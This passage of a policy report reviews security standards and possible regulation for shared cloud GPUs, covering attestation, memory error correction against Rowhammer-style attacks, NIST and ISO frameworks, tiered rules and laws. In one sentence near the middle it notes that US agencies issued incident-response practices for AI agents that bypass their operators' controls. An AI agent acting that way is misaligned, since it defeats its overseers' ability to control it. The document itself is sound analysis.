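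Open firmware and independent review would not remove the need to trust NVIDIA, because the company would still hold the signing keys and reading the code does not show whether the chip matches its design. But more people could notice mistakes, and a regulator could judge the design on more than the company's own description.

### Identifying a GPU without the maker's keys

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a check that does not use NVIDIA's keys. An ordinary program measures how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. The pattern depends on the physical layout of the chip, so it can serve as a fingerprint. The tenant records the pattern at the start of the rental and later checks whether it still matches.

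Alpay and Alpay tested a rented V100, H200, RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000 and B200. The RTX 5090's fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load. The measurements also distinguished three generations of hardware by their memory. The V100's memory behaved as a single block, the H200's was split in two, and on the B200, crossing the boundary between the two chips in its package added 30 clock cycles to an access. An operator that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 would therefore have trouble passing the test. The method also uses network delays to estimate where the machine is.

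The evidence for identifying an individual card is weaker. The program distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products with different numbers of processing units. To notice that the operator had swapped one A10 for another, a tenant would need cards of the same model to have different fingerprints. Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for that claim, and they did not study how other tenants on the same card would affect the measurements.

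The method also cannot prove that the firmware is intact, and an operator can refuse to run the method. Alpay and Alpay say it works for cooperative hosts and that the manufacturer's attestation is stronger on cards that support it.

A regulator could still use it for spot checks on older and cheaper cards, which have no attestation. For example, an inspector could rent a GPU and test whether it matches the model on the invoice. That would catch an operator who substitutes cheaper hardware, but not one who copies a tenant's data.

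## Which existing standards already apply, and what do they leave out?

An operator can already hold several security certificates, but they don't prove that its GPUs are safe to share. Some of the standards behind them set out how a company should manage security, others how an operator should build and run a computing system, and others what a single device has to do. Most of these standards deal with access to data, and a few deal with leftover data or firmware. None requires an operator to switch on error-correcting memory (ECC) on a GPU.

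### Standards for the organisation

ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must show an auditor that it identifies its risks, chooses controls for them and reviews the results. Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, and clause 6.1.3 lets a company leave out any of them if it can justify the omission.

Two of these controls could apply to a GPU that passes to a new user. A.8.10 requires a company to delete information it no longer needs, and A.7.14 requires it to check that equipment with storage media holds no sensitive data before reuse. Neither mentions GPUs, and both leave the erasure method to the company. A companion standard for cloud services, ISO/IEC 27017, adds a control on separating customers' virtual environments (CLD.9.5.1). It does not specify how strong the separation has to be, so an operator could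 argue that both time-slicing and hardware partitions comply.

ISO/IEC 27001 covers ECC only indirectly. Control A.8.8 requires a company to track technical vulnerabilities, evaluate its exposure and take appropriate measures. An operator that rents out RTX A6000s should therefore have assessed NVIDIA's August 2026 notice on Rowhammer. But it could record that it accepts the risk, leave ECC off and keep its certificate.

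A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on the controls a company describes, judged by criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. Only the security criteria are mandatory. One of them, CC6.5, requires a company to make the data on a physical asset unrecoverable before it stops protecting that asset. This fits the disposal of a server better than the reuse of a GPU, which the operator keeps and reassigns to another tenant.

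The SOC 2 criteria mention neither ECC nor signed device reports. Accountants call a SOC 2 examination an "attestation", but this is unrelated to a GPU's signed report about its firmware. Two operators with clean SOC 2 reports may have promised quite different things, so a tenant has to read the description of the controls as well as the auditor's opinion.

NIST's SP 800-53 is much more specific, with more than 1,000 controls and enhancements. US federal agencies select a low, moderate or high baseline of these controls according to the harm a breach would do. The control closest to a tenant's concerns is SC-4, which requires an organisation to "prevent unauthorized and unintended information transfer via shared system resources". STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a searchable copy of the catalogue, lists it in the moderate and high baselines. SC-4 keeps a previous user's information from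 whoever uses the resource next, which should include data left in a GPU's registers and local memory.

NIST's explanation of SC-4 excludes covert channels, including timing channels. SC-31 covers these separately, requiring an organisation to look for covert channels and estimate how much data they could carry. For a partitioned GH200, that estimate would have to account for the channel that researchers have already demonstrated. But SC-31 and two controls that bear on attestation are not in any of the three baselines.

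| SP 800-53 control | What it requires | In the moderate baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| SC-4 | keep one user's information from reaching another through shared resources | yes |
| SC-39 | run each process in its own separate domain | yes |
| SI-16 | protect memory against unauthorised code | yes |
| SC-31 | find covert channels and estimate their capacity | no |
| IA-3(4) | identify devices by attestation | no |
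| SI-7(9) | verify the integrity of the start-up process | no |

SI-16, "Memory Protection", is meant to stop an attacker's code from running in memory. An operator can meet it without detecting flipped bits, so it is no substitute for ECC.

The moderate baseline is more useful against physical attacks such as TEE.fail. It covers building entry (PE-3), surveillance (PE-6) and visitor records (PE-8), but not the enhancement for detecting hardware tampering, PE-3(5). An operator could therefore know who entered the building without knowing whether anyone attached a device to a server's memory.

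### Standards for the system

NIST has gone further for high-performance computing, where supercomputers also run many users' programs on shared GPUs. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (SP 800-223; Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) divides these systems into four zones, for user access, management, computing and data storage. Its recommendations include cleaning compute nodes (the servers that run users' jobs) between jobs, but it is an analysis and sets no controls.

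The controls came in SP 800-234, an overlay that adapts a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. The 2025 draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), took the 287 controls of the moderate baseline, added a limit on simultaneous sessions, and included extra guidance or discussion for 60 of the resulting 288. The final version, published in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), has the same baseline and the same number of adapted controls.

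The draft adapted only one control, SC-4, under the heading "Shared GPUs and Accelerators". It states that systems with accelerators should clear user data from them before reassigning them to the next user. This is the clearest existing requirement for clearing GPUs. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where two of the overlay's authors work, already clears its GPUs this way. The phrase "user data in the accelerator" is broad enough to cover registers and local memory. But the overlay does not include a test, and NIST offers it as voluntary guidance outside government.

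Two other rules in the draft would suit a GPU cloud almost unchanged. Users may reach only the compute nodes the scheduling software has assigned to them (AC-2), and administrators' routes into the management zone should not overlap with users' routes (AC-17(4)). An open management network, one of the failures Nanos and colleagues found at commercial providers, would violate the second rule.

Much of the remaining guidance relaxes the general rules to keep security from slowing the machines. For example, the draft allows unencrypted traffic inside the system if the operator uses private networks instead (SC-8). That is a reasonable compromise for a national laboratory that approves its users, but a GPU cloud sells access to anyone who pays, and its tenants' traffic may share the same switches.

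The draft also suggests that when many nodes are identical, scanning one of them for vulnerabilities may be enough (RA-5). This works for software but not for Rowhammer, because cards of the same model differ widely in how vulnerable they are to it.

Guo, Licata and colleagues did not design the overlay for tenants who distrust each other. They note that a multi-tenant HPC system may need its own overlay, which could build on theirs. The draft does not mention ECC or attestation.

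### The draft for AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft, SP 800-239, applies the same zones to AI data centres and identifies most of the dangers described earlier. It warns about data left in GPU memory, Rowhammer, silent data corruption and attacks on firmware, which it ranks among the most significant threats to an AI data centre.

The proposed remedies are much less specific than the threats:

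- For leftover data, the draft explains the risk of inadequate clearing, but does not tell operators when to clear a GPU or which parts of it.
- For Rowhammer, it describes damage to a model's accuracy, and leaves out both ECC and the possibility that an attacker could take over the host, as GPUBreach did.
- For silent data corruption, it recommends software checks, screening of hardware and redundancy, and points to Google's combination of all three.
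- For firmware, it recommends a hardware root of trust, but no check between tenants.

The draft also recommends confidential computing but does not mention attestation, without which the tenant cannot tell whether the protection is on. It sets no thresholds, deadlines or tests, so an inspector could not use it to pass or fail an operator. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines and acknowledge that established standards for AI data centre security are lacking. The law firm Wiley comments in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* that the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners but puts more of the work on operators.

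The comment period for Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST had not published a revised version by early December. The HPC documents suggest how long the remaining steps may take. According to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* (2017), a page the group still updates, comments on the HPC overlay closed in August 2025 and the final text appeared nine months later. At that pace, SP 800-239 would be final around June 2027. The final HPC overlay came 27 months after the final HPC analysis, and the same gap would put an overlay for AI data centres in the second half of 2029.

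This is a rough projection from one earlier case, and NIST may move faster this time because the White House's AI Action Plan calls for such standards. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced a workshop for July 2026 on current and upcoming standards. Its topics include physical security, staffing and supply-chain questions that the draft leaves out. But a regulator who wants requirements before 2029 probably cannot wait for NIST to write them.

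NIST is also writing overlays for AI systems, known as COSAiS. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* lists their use cases as generative, predictive and agentic AI, so they concern what an organisation does with a model, not how a cloud separates the tenants on a GPU. A related document, the Cyber AI Profile, sets out desired results for securing AI and defending against AI-enabled attacks, but Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that it gives no specific instructions for achieving them.

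### What a study of training centres found

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared the most widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and SP 800-53, with the needs of AI training. It concluded that these standards work well in the environments they were written for but were not designed for AI training. It found six gaps, in network traffic, management systems, hardware and firmware supply, saved copies of models, detection of attacks, and physical security.

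The study covers only single-owner, single-tenant data centres that train the most advanced models. A cloud that rents out eighths of a GPU is almost the opposite case, but several of the gaps matter there too.

The gap in management systems carries over most directly to shared GPU computing. The foundation warns that a compromise of the management controllers (BMCs) or the software that runs a cluster can spread throughout it, and advises operators to isolate the management network and give it the highest level of protection. An attacker first has to get into a training centre but can rent access to shared infrastructure, where one compromised controller can expose several customers.

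The supply-chain gap is also wider for shared GPUs. The foundation points out that a few companies make most of the hardware, so buyers have little bargaining power over firmware. A large AI laboratory may still get some concessions, but the customer of a small GPU cloud has almost no influence. Earlier tenants may also have tampered with the hardware, which is not a risk in a single-tenant centre.

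Sharing changes the network traffic problem more. Training moves too much data between servers inside the data centre for ordinary inspection equipment to handle, so the foundation worries that intruders will go unnoticed. When several customers use the same network, the operator also has to keep their traffic apart, and intruders are harder to detect where tenants use confidential computing.

Training software regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which it can resume after a failure. The foundation recommends treating checkpoint storage as highly sensitive. In a shared facility the tenant owns the checkpoints and the operator runs the storage, so a standard would have to divide responsibility for protecting them, for example by having the tenant encrypt the checkpoints and keep the key.

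The study's scope also leaves out the protections tenants need against one another and against the operator. A centre with one tenant has no other customers who could spy on it through timing or find data it left behind. Its owner also has less need for attestation, since it controls the building and the machines.

The foundation recommends adapting an existing catalogue instead of writing a new one, and suggests the high baseline of SP 800-53, which is stricter than the moderate baseline used for the HPC overlay. For shared GPUs, the high baseline alone would not help much, because it also lacks the controls on covert channels (SC-31) and device attestation (IA-3(4)). An overlay can add controls from outside its baseline, as the HPC overlay did with its limit on sessions. An overlay for shared GPUs could start from the HPC text, add those two controls and include a new one for ECC.

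*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another think tank, proposes that NIST's Computer Security Division develop an AI data centre standard with the agency's AI centre. The foundation also wanted a common vocabulary and response plans for incidents such as the theft of a model's weights. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the three agencies have since released 10 voluntary practices, but these cover AI agents that bypass their operators' controls, not stolen weights.

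### Standards for the device

NIST's SP 800-193 (2018) covers the firmware of a computer's components, including the GPU and the management controller. Section 4.2 requires a device to accept only updates with a valid signature and to block any other way of changing its firmware. Section 4.3 requires the device to detect corrupted firmware, and section 4.4 requires a way to restore a good copy.

On a bare-metal server, the firmware guidelines in NIST SP 800-193 should stop a tenant from leaving altered firmware for the next tenant. But NIST does not certify devices against them, so a buyer often has to rely on the manufacturer's own claim of compliance. A device can also comply without proving to anyone outside the server which firmware it is running.

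FIPS 140-3 (2019) is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and stores keys. Accredited laboratories test each module at one of four security levels. On a GPU with confidential computing, the circuits that encrypt traffic and sign attestation reports could form such a module. The standard takes its requirements from ISO/IEC 19790, which requires a way to erase the module's keys (clause 7.9) and stronger physical protection at each higher level (clause 7.7).

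Under FIPS 140-3, the manufacturer decides where the certified module begins and ends. If the module includes only the encryption circuits, the certificate does not cover clearing a tenant's data from the GPU's main memory. A certificate for circuits inside a processor would not cover the wiring between the processor and its memory, where the TEE.fail researchers attached their equipment. The standard does not require ECC or attestation.

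Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, could cover far more. Laboratories use it to evaluate whether a product meets a list of requirements, which the manufacturer writes or takes from a shared profile for that type of product. Part 2 of the standard is a catalogue of possible requirements, and several of them closely match the needs of tenants on a shared GPU:

- FDP_RIP makes earlier contents unavailable when a resource changes hands.
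- FDP_SDI monitors stored data for errors, as ECC does.
- FRU_RSA sets quotas, so that one user cannot take all of a resource.
- FDP_IFF can cap the capacity of hidden channels.

A manufacturer can also write its own requirements where the Common Criteria catalogue has none, as it might have to for attestation. Buyers therefore have to read the requirements behind a certificate to know what it covers. A GPU maker could get a certificate for the way its card checks firmware signatures and leave out everything about sharing. To prevent this, a regulator would need to commission a profile for shared GPUs and require certification against it. Each evaluation also applies to only one version in one configuration, and NVIDIA updates its drivers and firmware often, so some certificates would soon describe a version that operators no longer run.

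The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre designs, has two programmes that address closed firmware. In one, called SAFE, approved security firms review a manufacturer's firmware in confidence and publish a short report listing the unfixed flaws and the hash of the version they reviewed. This is close to the independent review that NVIDIA's closed firmware would need. If the published hash matched a measurement in the GPU's attestation report, a tenant would know that an outside firm had reviewed the firmware running on its card. However, reviewers can miss flaws, and the review doesn't cover ECC settings or how the operator cleans the card.

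The other programme, Caliptra, is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and GPUs. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started it in 2022. It measures firmware at start-up and signs the results, which supports attestation. Outsiders can inspect its circuit design and firmware. Caliptra does not separate tenants or protect memory against bit flips.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) surveys 84 technical standards relevant to proving what a computer is running. Only 12 of them (14%) apply specifically to GPUs, but another 47 do not depend on the type of processor, so 59 in total could apply to a GPU. Ruiloba Portilla collected and sorted the standards with AI tools and checked the results by hand, so these figures are approximate.

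Attestation protocols were the largest group in the survey, with 17 standards, but none works across all manufacturers' systems. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that there is not yet a standardised way to verify AI work on GPUs that operators can deploy. That is somewhat too pessimistic, because NVIDIA's recent cards already send attestation reports through SPDM, an open protocol. However, SPDM standardises how messages are exchanged and leaves each manufacturer to choose and explain its own measurements, so tenants still cannot tell whether a GPU's report covers ECC.

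The survey found only one standard for protecting software while it runs, and rated it of little use for this purpose. Standards therefore do little to protect a system that passes its start-up check but is attacked days later.

### What a certified operator can still leave out

Suppose the medical firm rents space on an A6000 from an operator with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a clean SOC 2 report. The operator also follows the HPC overlay, so it clears the card before assigning it to a new user and keeps its management network separate. It could still run other customers' containers on the card alongside the firm's, with ECC off. No requirement in these standards mentions either practice, so an auditor who objected would have to rely on general duties to manage risk.

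The table sets out what each standard covers.

| Standard | What it applies to | Isolation of tenants | Memory | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | a company's security management | general; cloud controls in ISO/IEC 27017 | deletion in general; no ECC | no |
| SOC 2 | controls that a company describes | general access control | disposal of data; no ECC | no |
| SP 800-53, moderate baseline | an organisation's information system | shared resources and processes; no covert channels | clearing implied by SC-4; no ECC | only as an optional extra, IA-3(4) |
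| SP 800-223 | architecture of an HPC system | separate zones | cleaning of nodes recommended; no ECC | no |
| SP 800-234 | controls for an HPC system | as in SP 800-53; several tenants may need another overlay | clearing of GPUs between users; no ECC | no |
| SP 800-239 (draft) | analysis of an AI data centre | threats only | leftover data and Rowhammer as threats; no ECC | no, but discusses roots of trust and confidential computing |
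| SP 800-193 | a device's firmware | no | no | no, the device checks itself |
| FIPS 140-3 | a cryptographic module | no | erasure of keys only | no |
| Common Criteria | a product, against a chosen list of requirements | possible | clearing and error monitoring possible | possible with a purpose-written requirement |
| Open Compute SAFE | one version of a device's firmware | no | no | a published hash to compare with a report |
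| Caliptra | a root of trust inside a chip | no | no | yes |

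## Should a minimum standard name a technique or a result?

No existing standard requires operators to enable error-correcting memory (ECC), so a regulator that wants it on shared GPUs would have to write the requirement itself. The requirement could name a technique ("ECC must be enabled") or a result ("No tenant may alter another tenant's memory under a specified test"). Scholars of regulation call the first kind of rule prescriptive and the second performance-based.

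Many rules fall somewhere between naming a technique and naming a result. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002), which summarises a workshop of academics and officials from a dozen US agencies, gives the example of a rule that vegetation beside a railway must not become a fire hazard. This leaves the railway far more choice than a rule that vegetation must stay three feet from the track. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, cites a 1988 court opinion that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from one requiring headlights. Similarly, a rule that GPU memory must correct any single wrong bit and detect any two is worded as a result, but the only way to meet it on a GDDR6 workstation card is to switch on ECC.

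### The case for each

An inspector can check "ECC must be enabled" by reading one setting, and the operator can comply the same day. Coglianese and colleagues report that working out how to meet a performance standard costs money, and that some small firms would rather have the regulator tell them exactly what to do. They also report that some workshop participants preferred prescriptive rules where the risk is high and existing technology works well. In July 2025, ECC seemed to meet both conditions.

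Prescriptive rules work badly when the regulated systems differ. In July 2021 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also oversees pipeline security, imposed detailed cybersecurity measures on pipeline companies. SecurityWeek cites a Politico report that companies' requests for workarounds and extra time overwhelmed the agency's cybersecurity team. A year later, TSA (2022) announced a version based on results.

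GPUs also differ in how they correct memory errors, so a rule that simply requires ECC leaves unclear whether the error correction built into HBM3 chips is enough or whether the memory controller must check the data as well. It would also make operators keep ECC on even if a future card prevented bit flips in a better way. A rule that specified the result would let them choose the cheapest method that worked.

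A regulator can only enforce a result that it can measure, and the wrong measure can cause new problems. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) gives the example of child-resistant medicine containers. The first US standard tested only whether children could open them. Many adults couldn't open them either, and some left them open, which made poisoning more likely.

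A memory rule could fail in the same way. If the test checked only for altered data, a card that crashed under attack or leaked information through the timing of extra refreshes would still pass. The test would have to cover those problems too.

*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found that the arguments for performance-based rules were still largely theoretical, with little evidence of how well such rules work in practice. The history of ECC on GPUs is useful for comparing rules that name a technique with rules that name a result.

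### Both rules in the ECC case

NVIDIA recommended ECC on 9 July 2025, the date given in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a message to an Israeli academic mailing list. Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 that they had defeated ECC. They published the attack, GPUThor, on 25 August.

Suppose a regulator had required ECC to be enabled from August 2025. An operator that had shared RTX A6000s among strangers with ECC on since then would still comply today, unless the regulator had changed the rule.

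The performance rule would have done no better with a fixed test. A test written in August 2025 would probably have used GPUHammer, the only published attack on this kind of memory at the time, and an A6000 with ECC on would have passed.

A performance rule that covered every published attack would have put those operators in breach on 25 August 2026. They could have complied again by giving each tenant a whole card and its own virtual machine, with the IOMMU on. The main difference is therefore that the ECC rule leaves tenants with the risk of a new discovery, while the open-ended performance rule puts it on the operator. The operator is better placed to bear that risk because tenants cannot change how it shares its cards, but it needs reasonable time to adapt.

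Testing is also slow. Lin and colleagues spent 24 hours per bank, and at that pace testing all 384 banks of an A6000 one at a time would take more than a year. With ECC on, they found one silent error in four days and about one detected error an hour. At those rates, a 24-hour test of one bank would have about a 22% chance of catching a silent error (1 − e^−0.25), while a three-hour test would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one detected error.

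The test should therefore fail a card for any uncorrectable error, even if no one has altered another tenant's data. This would also catch cards that an attacker can easily crash. A laboratory would have to test several cards of each model.

### Choosing control by control

In a 2018 report on regulating high-hazard industries, the US National Academies criticised simple lists of the general advantages of each type of rule. More usefully, Coglianese and colleagues argue that performance standards are easier to apply when the regulator can observe the actual result. A regulator trying to prevent a rare disaster has to rely on predictions.

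A rule that names the result works well for clearing memory between tenants, because an inspector can write a known pattern to memory and check whether the next tenant can read it. Naming a technique would be awkward because AMD's and NVIDIA's cards need different steps. To prevent escape from a virtual machine, the rule should name techniques, such as separate virtual machines and a deadline for fixes, because an inspector's failure to escape is weak evidence that nobody else can.

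Rowhammer falls in between, and the payment-card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, offers a model for such cases. Data Protection Report's *PCI DSS v4.0* explains that each requirement now also has a stated objective, which a company may meet by a method other than the one prescribed. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which publishes the standard, intends this customized approach for "risk-mature entities", such as companies with their own risk-management department. According to PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Is the Customized Approach Right for Your Organization*, the company has to document its controls and analyse the risks.

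PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* distinguishes the customized approach from compensating controls, which are for a company that a constraint prevents from meeting a requirement. A GPU rule could allow both. An operator whose newer cards prevent bit flips without ECC would use the customized approach and show that the cards pass the rule's test. An operator with A6000s would compensate by giving each tenant a whole card and a virtual machine. Later PCI SSC guidance allows a company to use both routes for the same requirement on different systems, which would suit an operator with mixed cards.

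### How other rules stay current

PCI SSC takes years to revise its standard. PCI SSC's *Securing the Future of Payments* (2022) reports that more than 200 organisations sent over 6,000 comments in the three years before version 4.0 appeared on 31 March 2022. The old version remained valid for two more years. Sutcliffe (2023), in *PCI DSS v4.0 Part 3*, counts 64 new requirements, of which 13 applied immediately to anyone assessed under the new version. The other 51 took effect on 31 March 2025, about six years after the consultation began. By comparison, GPU attacks went from the first bit flips to defeating ECC in a little over a year.

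Version 4.0 also replaced the word "firewall" with "network security controls", to cover newer products that do the same job. A GPU rule could likewise require "memory error protection", with the qualifying kinds given in a separate list.

The council can act faster on a single technique, but its deadlines are not always firm. In April 2015 it stopped accepting SSL, an old way of encrypting internet connections, as strong cryptography. PCI SSC's *Migrating from SSL and Early TLS* warned that anyone still using SSL risked a breach. Companies had until 30 June 2016 to replace it, but in December 2015 the council moved the deadline to 30 June 2018, according to PCI SSC's *How should entities apply the new SSL/TLS migration dates*. Companies could therefore keep using SSL for more than three years after the council rejected it.

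TSA uses rules that expire. Its July 2022 directive lasted one year, so the agency had to decide whether to renew or change it. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E*, a later renewal, cites a law that lets the agency issue urgent directives without advance notice or public comment. Skipping those steps makes quick changes possible, but may also explain why the first version fitted the industry so badly.

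A GPU standard could set out the required results in a text that rarely changes, and list approved techniques, tests and vulnerable card models in a schedule that the regulator can revise within weeks. Each technique's approval would expire after 12 months unless the regulator renewed it. If ECC had entered the schedule on the day NVIDIA recommended it, it would have come up for renewal on 9 July 2026, about ten weeks after NVIDIA learned of GPUThor and almost seven weeks before the public did.

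The regulator would still have renewed ECC's listing unless someone had told it about the attack. Chip makers should therefore have to tell the regulator in confidence when they learn that a listed technique has failed. The regulator could then move the affected cards to safer uses without publishing the attack. Moving the cards might hint to attackers that a flaw exists, but it would give tenants some protection during the embargo.

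### One floor or several tiers

A single minimum standard for all operators would be simple but hard to set at the right level. One that allowed strangers to share a GPU would give patients' records too little protection, while one that required confidential computing would end the cheapest rentals.

Tiers could depend on how tenants share the hardware, which is closely related to the risk and already known to the operator. The sensitivity of the work matters too, but often only the tenant knows it, and letting the operator inspect workloads to find out would weaken confidentiality. Tenants would therefore have to declare sensitive work, and some would understate its sensitivity to save money.

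The operator's size is a poor basis for tiers of requirements. A leaked medical record does the same harm whether it comes from a large cloud or a small one, and attackers would look for the providers with the weakest requirements. Small firms could instead have longer deadlines and simpler paperwork. PCI DSS bases some requirements on a company's role, and 11 of the 64 new requirements in version 4.0 apply only to service providers.

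### A sample rule

The rule below is an illustration, not any regulator's proposal, and its numbers are placeholders. Its tiers depend on how tenants share the hardware. A tenant that declares sensitive data would get tier 3 unless it chose otherwise in writing. In every tier, the server would have to block and log any attempt by a GPU to reach host memory outside its assigned area.

| | Tier 1: part of a card | Tier 2: a whole card or server | Tier 3: confidential computing |
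|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A test tenant in its own virtual machine cannot recover a pattern written by an earlier or current neighbour, or slow a neighbour's test program by more than 10%. | During the rental, no other tenant's program runs on the card or uses a direct link to it. | An inspector with administrator rights on the host cannot read a pattern that a test tenant has placed in main memory or GPU memory. |
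| Memory | ECC is on, tenants cannot switch it off, and sampled cards of the model show no uncorrectable error in the current Rowhammer test. | ECC is on at handover. Models that fail the Rowhammer test go only to tenants with their own virtual machine or a whole server. | ECC stays on throughout, and the operator reports any uncorrectable error to the tenant within an hour. |
| Firmware | The operator installs critical firmware and driver fixes within 30 days of release. | Before each handover, all firmware matches the maker's approved versions, and the tenant cannot connect to the management controller. | As in tier 2, and the operator installs critical fixes within 14 days. |
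| Attestation | No device report. The operator states the card model, sharing method and ECC setting, and a spot check confirms them. | The operator signs a list of the server's processors and GPUs, and their identifiers match it. | The tenant can verify fresh reports from the processor and every GPU, and all of them appear on the signed list. |

The medical firm would process patients' letters in tier 3 and could design its public leaflets in tier 1. Tier 1 allows an approved substitute for ECC if the card passes the same test. An A6000 would fail that test even with ECC on, but the operator could still rent it out in tier 2.

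Some requirements are less strict than they look. The slowdown test doesn't detect every side channel, and the Rowhammer test covers only known attacks. Tier 3 also depends on physical controls at the data centre.

### The cost to small providers

ECC adds little cost, but a rule that bars unrelated tenants from sharing vulnerable cards would be expensive, because tenants who used to share an A6000 would each need a whole card. The Next Web reports that short-term GPU capacity already costs twice as much as long-term capacity, and that giving each tenant a card would raise the price further. The rule could also reduce competition, because large clouds can spread these costs over more customers and card types than small providers can.

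Shared testing would remove part of the burden, because a laboratory could test each card model once for the whole market and small operators would only have to follow the published list. Lin and colleagues planned to release their attack code on 15 November 2026, which should help laboratories run the test, though it also helps attackers. Tier 1 would stay open to newer cards that pass, so customers who need an eighth of a card could still rent that share.

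Some prices would rise anyway, and some providers that depend on old workstation cards might close. A regulator could delay the rule for them, but their customers would then bear the risk, often without knowing it.

### Older cards that cannot comply

Replacing cards early is expensive, so the sample rule limits what an operator may do with a weak card instead of banning the card. A company can also keep using its A6000s for its own work.

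Cards with incomplete evidence are harder to judge. NVIDIA says its HBM2e cards showed no bit flips under GPUThor's methods. The Next Web, citing BleepingComputer, reports that the GPUThor paper still describes a takeover as possible on the A100, which uses HBM2e. The regulator could allow the A100 in tier 1 for 12 months while laboratories test more of its memory.

The SSL extension shows why any grace period needs conditions. The regulator could grant extra time only to operators that put an interim protection in place, such as separate virtual machines with the IOMMU on, instead of moving the deadline for everyone.

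### Dependence on one chip maker

If only one company's products can meet a rule, the rule effectively requires buying them. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* quotes the US budget office as saying it is misleading to call a rule a performance standard if "there is only one feasible way to meet it." Tier 3 comes close to this today because NVIDIA makes most of the GPUs known to support confidential computing.

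Ruiloba Portilla argues that a mandate must either name particular vendors' products, which locks customers in, or accept different methods that may not be equally secure. The sample rule accepts different methods but applies the same tests to all of them. Any maker could qualify by letting a tenant verify a fresh signed report against published reference values. Makers could choose their own protocol, though a common one such as SPDM would make checks easier.

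Relying on NVIDIA's advice creates a similar problem. NVIDIA recommends data-centre products, and OSG passed that advice on to its members. The advice may be sound, but NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in selling newer cards. A regulator should ask independent laboratories which models are safe, and should not make tier 3 compulsory for ordinary work while there is so little competition.

### A floor that becomes a ceiling

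Operators may do only what the rule requires, and some may cheat. Volkswagen evaded US limits on diesel emissions for seven years, and the judgment against it was $14.7 billion. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, compare the Volkswagen case with one from 1998, in which makers of heavy-duty diesel engines paid $83 million to settle similar claims.

A GPU operator could cheat by recognising an inspector's account and assigning it to a better server. The rule should ban this. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* says US emissions law had a similar ban on "defeat devices" before the Volkswagen case. That ban did not stop Volkswagen, so the regulator would also need test accounts that look like ordinary customers.

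Honest operators can also become complacent. The rule could require an operator that learns a listed protection has failed on its cards to separate the affected tenants or tell them within seven days, even if the schedule hasn't changed yet. Under that duty, an operator could not have relied on the ECC setting alone to keep sharing its A6000s among strangers after 25 August 2026.

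## Which laws could make a minimum standard binding?

None of the main American, European, British or Chinese laws on data centre security requires an operator to switch on error-correcting memory (ECC) or to let tenants attest a GPU. US export rules came closest, with detailed conditions for foreign data centres, but the Commerce Department removed them in November 2026. The European Union probably has the shortest route to a binding rule, because the European Commission already sets detailed security requirements for cloud companies and can amend them. The US government could quickly impose a standard only on operators that sell to it or that want American chips abroad. Congress would have to pass a law to cover the rest.

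| Law or bill | Whom it binds | Main penalty | Stage on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on remote access to chips | chip exporters and data centres abroad | just under $375,000 per violation, or twice the value of the deal if that is higher | in force |
| FedRAMP (US) | clouds that sell to federal agencies | loss of authorisation | in force |
| NIS2 (EU) | medium and large cloud and data centre companies | up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, or more if a country chooses | in force through national laws |
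| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (UK) | medium and large cloud companies | £17 million | in force |
| Classified protection scheme (China) | anyone who runs a network in China | 10 million yuan | in force |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | makers of connected products sold in the EU | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | reporting duties in force, the rest due in December 2027 |
| Chip Security Act (US) | exporters of advanced chips | none of its own in the 2025 text | cleared for the final defence bill, not passed |
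| Senator Warner's two bills (US) | AI developers and large data centres | about $100,000 a day | introduced in July 2026 |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | would add data centres | £17 million or 4% of turnover | introduced in November 2025 |
| Data centre validated end user programme (US) | data centres abroad that wanted easier access to chips | loss of status | removed on 19 November 2026 |

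### Export control

*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, expanded a programme for trusted foreign buyers to include data centres. An approved data centre could receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment if it accepted security conditions. The United States has little direct authority over data centres in other countries, so it tied the conditions to chip access.

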